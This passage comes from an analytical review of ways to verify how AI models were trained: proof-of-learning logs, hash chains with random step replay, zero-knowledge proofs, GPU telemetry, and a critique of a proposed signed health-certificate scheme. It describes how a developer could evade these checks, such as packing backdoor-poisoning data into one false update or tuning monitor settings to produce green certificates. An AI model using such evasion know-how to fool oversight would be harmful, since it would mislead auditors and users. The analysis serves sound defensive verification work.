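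The other solution is to accept small differences. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that a developer save intermediate weights, a list of the data used at each step, signatures of that data, and the training settings. A verifier can then repeat chosen steps. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) states the condition for a valid log as

d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

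Here θᵢ stands for the saved weights, xᵢ for the data, and g for the training rule. The distance d between the saved result and the repeated one must not exceed the tolerance ε.

If the tolerance is wide enough to allow for rounding differences, it also lets a dishonest developer make deliberate changes of the same size. With a tolerance of 0.01 and 300 saved intervals, changes in the same direction could add up to a distance of 3, and every interval would still pass.

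Another group published a more direct attack on the scheme, using "adversarial examples", in August 2021, and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) presented further attacks. A log that passes this kind of check is therefore weaker evidence of honest training than the original proposal suggested.

*OVIG* (2026) compares gradients instead of weights and sets its tolerance from the numerical differences that occur in practice. This should leave less room for cheating than a guessed tolerance, but it can't eliminate it.

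### Checking which data the model saw

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud looked for traces of the training data in the checkpoints themselves. According to *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the method works because a language model briefly overfits to text it has just seen. A checkpoint should therefore predict recent batches slightly better than comparable text from elsewhere in the training set. If the developer claims a false order or data that the model never saw, the pattern won't match the claim.

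This method doesn't require repeating the full training run, but it is much better at detecting when declared data was left out than when undeclared data was added. A model trained on everything in the declared list shows the expected pattern even if it was also trained on something else. In Liu and Sharma's tests, the method could not reliably detect added data, and a backdoor would usually be introduced through added data.

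Their own system combines a signed hash chain with random repetition. It records short fingerprints of the weights, the optimiser's state and the batch before and after every update. The fingerprints after one update must match those before the next, so a secret change between two steps breaks the chain. The software also repeats a random 1% of the updates and checks the results.

Most of the saving comes from the fingerprint of the weights. The software multiplies each weight matrix by a small fixed matrix and computes a digest of the result, so it doesn't have to store or move every weight. Liu and Sharma prove that a change which leaves this product unchanged must alter more than a few weights. They also tried to alter a model with 100 million weights without changing its fingerprint. Every altered version they report either failed the check or behaved almost the same as the original.

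Checking every update made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory for a model with 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs. That overhead is small for such frequent checks, though still noticeable in a large run.

The chance of catching a cheat depends on how many updates it affects. If k updates are false and the software repeats each one with a probability of 1%, the chance of catching at least one is

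1 − 0.99ᵏ

The chance of detection is 1% for a single false update, 92% for 250 and over 99% for 500. Liu and Sharma spread their test attacks evenly over training and detected them almost every time. But 250 poisoned documents would easily fit into one of OPEN-1B's batches, so they could all be added in a single false update. A developer who wanted to avoid detection would have a reason to try this, though the backdoor might not survive if the model saw all its documents in one step, early or late in training.

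Another weakness is that the signing program runs on the developer's own machine. Its designers disguise the code to make tampering difficult and assume that the developer can't imitate or alter it. That assumption may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, their first use for the system, but a company with a lot of money at stake could put far more effort into breaking it.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that if all the digests come from the developer, they can be consistent with one another and still describe a computation that never took place. They propose that an independent auditor attach a device to the cables between the machines to record digests of the traffic. The developer would later have to show that the declared training produces exactly this traffic.

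The whole scheme would add an estimated 2% to 10% to the cost of a run like that of Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights. Storing the weights would take about 810 gigabytes per step, so the developer would keep only the last 100 steps, or 81 terabytes. None of these figures has been measured. The scheme doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K2.

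### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Repeating a step requires the weights and data, which developers rarely want to share. A zero-knowledge proof of training removes the need to share them. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a way for a developer to prove that a model was trained correctly on a fixed dataset without revealing anything else about the model or the data.

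The developer first publishes a short fingerprint of the data and the weights, called a commitment, which rules out later changes. The software then expresses every operation of the training step as equations between whole numbers. Each entry of a matrix product, for example, is a sum of many terms. A method called sumcheck checks a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the prover must give a matching answer. A false claim has almost no chance of passing every round.

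An accepted proof can rule out cheating such as swapped data, skipped or reordered updates, and changed settings, according to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025). But it shows only that training followed the declared procedure. If the declared training text has "yes" and "no" exchanged throughout, the proof is just as valid.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a model, because it is long and each step depends on the one before. According to Liu and Sharma, the first proof system for deep learning, *zkDL* (2023), took under a second to prove each update of a model with 10 million weights. Proofs for larger models have since become possible, but mainly for LoRA fine-tuning.

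Xia and colleagues report that their VeriLoRA system takes 122 to 249 seconds on one GPU to prove one LoRA step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. This is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Much of the work comes from intermediate values, because the proof must account for all of them. For a model with 7 billion weights, the software allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total and fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because it handles one layer at a time.

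If proving a training step took 1,000 times as long as running it, one of OPEN-1B's 28-second steps would take almost 8 hours to prove, and the whole run would take about 72 years on the same hardware. The real factor could well be higher, because full pretraining changes all the weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 500,000.

These proofs also describe a slightly different computation from the one that took place. They use whole numbers, while GPUs use rounded fractions in formats such as bfloat16, so the software must convert the model first. This matters for claims about a model's health because some failures, such as the time-bomb loss spikes, come from the rounding itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the GPU's actual arithmetic for randomly chosen steps, and expect a working prototype to take about three years.

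A proof about a single checkpoint may be more useful for measurements than a proof of every training step. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed value of the training objective on inputs that an auditor selects. The computation required doesn't depend on how long training took. For 512 tokens and a model with 13 billion weights, Xia and colleagues report that generating the proof takes 131 seconds and checking it takes under half a second.

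This would let outsiders verify the loss on text they choose, instead of relying on the developer's own claim. It would have caught a developer who reported a false held-out loss, but not one who hid spikes during training. The timings need some caution because they add up the times of operations measured separately on artificial numbers.

### Chip telemetry

GPUs also produce measurements unrelated to the model's loss or weights. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine built-in counters once per second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speeds. Reading them doesn't measurably slow the GPU and doesn't reveal the weights or the data.

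The researchers recorded about 1,400 runs on nine GPU models. Some runs trained a model, some generated answers with one, and others did unrelated work such as rendering video. A classifier that used 30 seconds of counter readings at a time distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the rest, so the likelihood ratio of a "training" result is about 32. It works partly because the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a text uses roughly three times as much energy as running only the forward pass on it.

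The same counters contain almost no information about whether training is going well, although they could show that a run has stopped or slowed down. SmolLM3's GPUs did the same operations with the faulty random seed as with the corrected one, so their power and temperature would have looked the same, giving a likelihood ratio of about 1 for that fault.

A developer could also leave runs out of the signed logs, and telemetry could help reveal them. If the counters on a cluster showed 1,000 hours of training and the signed records accounted for only 700, the verifier could ask about the other 300. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes this resource accounting, along with repeated computation on several different trusted machines.

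The verifier can't yet trust the counters, because an operator who controls the software can replace the readings. Rahman and Tajdari list three missing safeguards: a way to read the counters that the operator can't tamper with, signatures from a key in the hardware, and proof that the monitoring program is the approved one. The verifier would also need a complete list of the developer's GPUs, since training on an unlisted cluster would not appear in the counters or the log.

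## The published proposal for signed health certificates

Ryan Fields proposed signed health certificates in two documents from February 2026. The *Model State Attestation Framework* (the Framework) presents the idea and its mathematics. *The Model Attestation Interface (MAI-1)* turns the idea into a specification for software that requests and checks the certificates (Fields, 2026).

Both documents are drafts by a single author. Neither reports a working implementation, a trial on a real model or an independent review. The download page for *The Model Attestation Interface (MAI-1)* offers a PDF but no software. The licence forbids commercial use and modified versions.

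Fields also keeps parts of the design in a private version, including the minimum probability of detecting a fault and the procedure for setting the entropy limit. Without a detection probability, nobody can calculate a certificate's likelihood ratio.

Larger groups are working on related ideas. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, which a working group has released for public review, extends hardware attestation beyond start-up to cover running systems, including AI workloads.

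### Three tiers

| Tier | What the system signs | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Platform | The identity of the hardware, firmware and software | At start-up and after any change to them |
| 2. Continuous measurements | Gradients, entropy, drift and internal structure | Gradients at every training step, entropy and drift for every batch, structure about every 1,000 steps |
| 3. Periodic audits | Benchmark results, fairness scores, checks for contaminated data and, where feasible, zero-knowledge proofs | At release, after fine-tuning, after a breach in tier 2, or about monthly |

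A Merkle root ties the three tiers together. Parts of the scheme already exist. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) uses trusted hardware and transparency logs to record which data and software produced a model, but it does not record the model's health.

Measuring gradients at every step is sensible because many spikes last only one step. A structural check every 1,000 steps would detect a 20-step disturbance only 2% of the time.

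Tier 2 requires training to run inside protected hardware, which can be very slow. Fields cites measurements in which training on four protected GPUs took eight times as long on average, and considers protected training across several GPUs unviable on NVIDIA's H100 generation. In its conclusion, the Framework states that signed measurements add less than 7% overhead for a model of any size, but that figure matches its results for single GPUs answering requests, not for training. It estimates about 1% overhead for pretraining on the newer Blackwell chips, which nobody had independently confirmed by February 2026.

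Fields expects tier 2 to remain useful even if an attacker breaks tier 1. But the tier 2 signing key depends on tier 1, so an attacker who stole the key could sign invented measurements.

### What a certificate contains

The two documents define the measurements differently:

| Property | Framework | Interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Norm at most about 10 times its moving average | Lyapunov exponent below a limit |
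| Entropy | Output entropy above a floor | The same, over a window of requests |
| Drift | KL divergence of current inputs from those at validation, below a limit | KL divergence of current outputs from those at validation, below a limit |
| Structure | Eigenvalues of a graph between 0.8 and 1.2 | Dirichlet energy within a band |
| Fifth measurement | A stability test for controllers, such as those in robots | Chip temperature below a limit |

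Only the gradient ratio and the eigenvalue band have numerical limits. The others depend on the model and its use.

Under the Interface, each certificate contains the measured values, their limits and a status. Green means every value is within its limits, yellow is a warning, and red triggers an intervention such as suspending the model. An entropy or temperature breach turns the status red at once, while a drift breach turns it yellow first, then red if the breach persists. At the strictest of three conformance levels, the system issues a certificate for every answer. At the commercial level, it must take measurements at least once an hour.

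Fields argues that publishing the limits prevents operators from grading themselves, because anyone can compare the limits with the measured values. An outsider could confirm that an entropy of 0.5 is above a floor of 0.4, but could not confirm that 0.4 was the right floor.

The Interface exempts model development before a decision to deploy. Pretraining usually falls in that period, so an operator could comply without any of the step-by-step pretraining records that the Framework describes.

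The accompanying test suite checks only the certificates. Fields (2026) states in *CTS-1 MAI-1 Conformance Test Suite* that an unsafe model with well-formed certificates will pass.

### The value of a record made at the time

The best argument for the proposal is that it would help settle disputes about past decisions. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan and the applicant sues two years later, after the bank has replaced the model several times. Without a fixed record, the court has to rely on the bank's later account of which model it used and how well that model was working. A receipt signed on the day of the decision would identify the weights, the answer and the measurements.

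Nobody at the bank knew at the time which values would matter in court, so the bank had less opportunity to select favourable ones. The record could also become more useful over time, because the Interface requires the measured values as well as the colour, and an expert could later apply a better threshold to them.

This argument is strongest for the model's identity, because the digest of the weights would be different if someone had secretly replaced the approved model. The health measurements are useful in court only if they differ between sound and faulty models.

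Fields doesn't claim that the certificates guarantee safe behaviour, and compares them to financial audits, which certify a process without guaranteeing that a company will stay solvent. The Interface adds that a model could pass every check and still discriminate against protected groups.

Part of the reasoning rests on Rice's theorem, which rules out a general procedure for deciding how arbitrary programs behave. A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length has only finitely many inputs, so the theorem doesn't rule out checking them all. But for OPEN-1B's vocabulary and texts of 4,096 tokens, the number of inputs has almost 21,000 digits, which is far too many to check, so the practical conclusion is the same.

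Fields writes that a model that passes all five checks is more likely to be operating correctly than one that doesn't. This may be true, but neither document supports it with data on sound and faulty models.

### The gradient limit

The Framework requires

‖gₜ‖ / (ḡₜ + ε) ≤ 10

at every step, where ḡₜ is the moving average of the norm and ε is a small constant. It doesn't give the decay of the average or the size of ε. The notation suggests that the average includes the current norm, in which case no jump can exceed the limit if the decay is 0.9.

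Using only past norms would fix this error, but some sound runs would fail the check. OPEN-1B and Manacá-1B both ended well, even though OPEN-1B's norm of 6.88 at step 43,737 was about 54 times its usual value and Manacá-1B's largest jump was about 245 times its usual value.

Fields also says that the ratio detects corruption, but the hardware errors that Ma and colleagues measured were far too small to push the ratio above 10.

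### Gradient stability after training

The Interface replaces the ratio with a Lyapunov exponent, which measures how quickly two nearly identical versions of a system move apart. If their weights differ by δ₀ at the start and by δₜ after t steps, the exponent is approximately

λ = (1/t) · log( ‖δₜ‖ / ‖δ₀‖ )

A difference that doubles in 100 steps gives an exponent of about 0.007 per step. A negative exponent means that the versions converge.

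The exponent measures something different from a spike, because a norm can jump for one step without separating the two versions for long, and the versions can move apart while their norms stay steady. A positive exponent may also be normal, since training itself seemed to enlarge small errors in the weights on Ma and colleagues' faulty machines while the loss stayed normal.

The exponent is also expensive to measure. The most direct method trains a second, slightly altered copy of the model, which doubles the computation.

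A finished model normally computes no gradients when it answers requests, and its weights don't change. Two slightly different sets of weights therefore stay the same distance apart, so the exponent is log(1)/t, or zero. The Interface still requires every certificate to include a value for gradient stability. With any positive limit, sound and faulty models would both always pass, so the likelihood ratio would be 1.

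### The entropy floor

Neither document gives a number for the entropy floor, and the Interface says it should depend on the model's use. But entropy also varies with the requests. Suppose a model's output entropy averages 0.2 nats on code and 1.2 nats on fiction. If its output is half code and half fiction, the average is 0.70. If code rises to 90%, the average falls to 0.30, and a floor of 0.4 would turn the status red even though the model hadn't changed.

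Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem, since Cui and colleagues' models ended with almost no entropy even when they had learned well.

The entropy floor is also poorly suited to its main purpose. Fields wants it to protect rare but important outputs, such as the mention of a collapsed lung in a medical report. Suppose one report in 1,000 should mention a certain finding and the model stops mentioning it. The entropy of the distribution over findings falls by less than 0.008 nats. A floor with any reasonable safety margin would miss this, while a direct test on scans that show the finding would reveal the omission.

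### The drift limit

The Framework calls its measure "representational drift", but the formula compares the inputs a model receives now with those it received at validation. If someone replaced a sound model with one that had a backdoor, and users sent the same requests, the measured drift would be the same.

The Interface measures outputs instead, so a change in either the model or the requests can affect the result. A fixed set of prompts would separate the two causes, but the definition doesn't require one.

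Estimating the divergence also requires choices that neither document specifies. Suppose the software sorts requests into 1,000 categories and compares the latest 10,000 requests with known shares from validation. Chance alone produces an average KL of about

(1,000 − 1) / (2 × 10,000) ≈ 0.05 nats

With only 5,000 requests, it produces about 0.10. A limit of 0.08 might therefore raise alarms whenever traffic was light.

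Another difficulty is that the KL divergence becomes infinite when a kind of request appears that was absent at validation. The software must therefore assume a small validation share for it, and the result depends on the share chosen. If the new kind makes up 1% of current requests, it adds 0.092 nats with an assumed share of one in a million, but only 0.023 nats with one in a thousand.

Fields proposes setting the limit with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the variation seen during validation. If conditions stay similar, this can control how often ordinary variation exceeds the limit, but it doesn't show how often a real fault would. With hourly measurements, even a 1% false alarm rate would still produce about 88 false alarms a year.

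### The structural band

The structural check starts from a graph of the model's internal representations. Each node has a vector of activations, and edges connect related nodes. The Dirichlet energy adds up the squared differences across the edges:

E = Σ ‖fᵢ − fⱼ‖²

For three nodes that are all connected to each other and have the values 1, 1 and 4, the energy is 0 + 9 + 9 = 18. Low energy means that connected nodes have similar activations.

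The Framework doesn't set a limit on this energy. It requires the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian to lie between 0.8 and 1.2. The Laplacian is a matrix with each node's number of connections on the diagonal and −1 for each edge. For the three connected nodes it is

L = (2 −1 −1; −1 2 −1; −1 −1 2)

Its eigenvalues are 0, 3 and 3. Every row of a graph Laplacian L adds up to zero, so multiplying L by a vector of ones gives zero. The smallest eigenvalue is therefore always 0, and no graph could pass a check that included it. Fields mentions monitoring the "top" 10 to 20 components, which probably excludes the zero eigenvalue, but the formula doesn't specify this.

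The other eigenvalues depend on the units. Giving every edge ten times the weight multiplies them all by ten. A normalised Laplacian removes this effect and keeps the eigenvalues between 0 and 2, but the result still depends on how many neighbours the software connects to each node. For a large random graph with d neighbours per node, the eigenvalues other than the one at zero lie roughly between

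1 − 2√(d−1)/d and 1 + 2√(d−1)/d

With 10 neighbours, this range is 0.4 to 1.6. With 200, it is about 0.86 to 1.14, which falls within the healthy band even though the connections are random.

A model that usefully separates its inputs into ten unconnected groups could fail, because the Laplacian would have ten eigenvalues of zero. Monitoring only the largest eigenvalues would avoid this failure, but then the random graph and the well-organised one could both pass. The Framework gives no reason for choosing 0.8 and 1.2.

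The Interface sets limits on the Dirichlet energy itself, based on values from validation. That avoids the problem with zero eigenvalues. But doubling all the activations quadruples the energy, even if a normalisation layer immediately cancels the doubling.

### The chip temperature limit

Chip temperature is easier to define, but a limit on it would have missed ByteDance's defective GPUs, which ran at the same temperatures as healthy ones. Fields derives the limit for a GPU's built-in cache partly from a standard for DDR5, a different kind of memory.

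### When a measurement becomes a target

A developer who needs green certificates has a reason to improve the numbers, whether or not the model improves. For example, OPEN-1B had a gradient norm of 6.88 against a usual value of 0.128, which gives a ratio of about 54 if ε is tiny. The developer could get this to pass without changing how the model trains. Setting ε to 1 lowers the ratio to 6.88/1.128, or about 6.1, and logging the norm after clipping at 1.0 lowers it to about 7.8.

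Entropy is just as easy to adjust. Sampling temperature is a setting that divides the logits before the softmax, so a higher value makes the model's choices more random. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17 nats. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes the probabilities to about 0.77, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.08, which raises the entropy to about 0.80 nats. This doesn't change the weights, though it may well make the answers worse.

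For the other measurements, a developer could choose a new drift baseline after every release or connect each node of the graph to more neighbours.

Stronger clipping can prevent loss spikes, and a lower learning rate can make a run more stable. But a certificate looks the same whether the developer's adjustments improved the run or only the measurements.

Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of faulty runs and 5% of sound runs breach a limit. The likelihood ratio of faulty to sound for a run without a breach is then 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. If developers tune their monitors until only 5% of faulty runs and 2% of sound runs breach the limit, the ratio rises to 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97, and a clean certificate gives almost no evidence that the run was sound.

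Fields acknowledges this problem but argues that satisfying all five measurements at once should be harder than satisfying one, and that the periodic audits use different methods. The audits may help, especially if the developer doesn't know the tests in advance. The first argument is weaker, because a developer can adjust each measurement separately. Someone who plants a backdoor may not need to adjust anything if the backdoor has little effect on the measurements.

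An independent body could remove some of this freedom by fixing the formulas and settings before training. It would need to specify the decay, ε and the point at which the software reads the norm, as well as the limit of 10.

### Does any law require such measurements?

Fields links the certificates to several laws and official rules. Judging by the summaries in the two documents, these laws and rules impose general duties to document, test and monitor a system. None of the summaries mentions gradient norms, entropy floors or eigenvalues.

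| Rule | Requirement, as Fields summarises it | Evidence Fields offers | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Representative training data without errors | A digest of the data | Shows that the data match an audited set, not that they are representative |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic logs of a system's operation | A signed receipt for each answer | Covers use, not training |
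| SR 11-7, US guidance on banks' models | Ongoing monitoring, including stability measures | Entropy, drift and structure | Only drift closely resembles the stability measure named |
| OMB M-26-04, US rules for buying language models | Bias evaluations, benchmark scores and adversarial testing | Health measurements and a report on the certificate system | Includes no measurement of bias |

A developer could meet these general duties with many kinds of records. As summarised, the duties allow signed training measurements but don't require them. In the last row, the Interface also contradicts its own disclaimer that the measurements don't detect bias. Its adversarial tests mostly check whether the system rejects forged or outdated certificates, which can't replace testing the model's answers.

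Drift has the clearest connection to existing practice. Fields notes that banks use the population stability index (PSI), which compares the shares of cases in different categories at two times:

PSI = Σ (P(k) − Q(k)) · log( P(k) / Q(k) )

This index equals KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P). For the earlier example of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1), it is about 0.88. Banks that already calculate it could easily add a KL measurement, but that measurement would describe a model in use rather than its training.

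Technical standards could set more specific requirements. Fields reports that no harmonised standards for the EU AI Act had appeared by February 2026 and hopes that future ones will recognise signed certificates. There is time for this, because the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

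Buyers and insurers could act sooner, because a contract can require records that no law mentions. The Interface includes model contract clauses, and Fields reports that the insurer Munich Re already examines how applicants monitor drift. The clauses require a conformance report, and most also give the buyer or insurer access to certificates or their history. They don't require detection or false-alarm rates, which an insurer would need to judge how much a green certificate lowers the risk.
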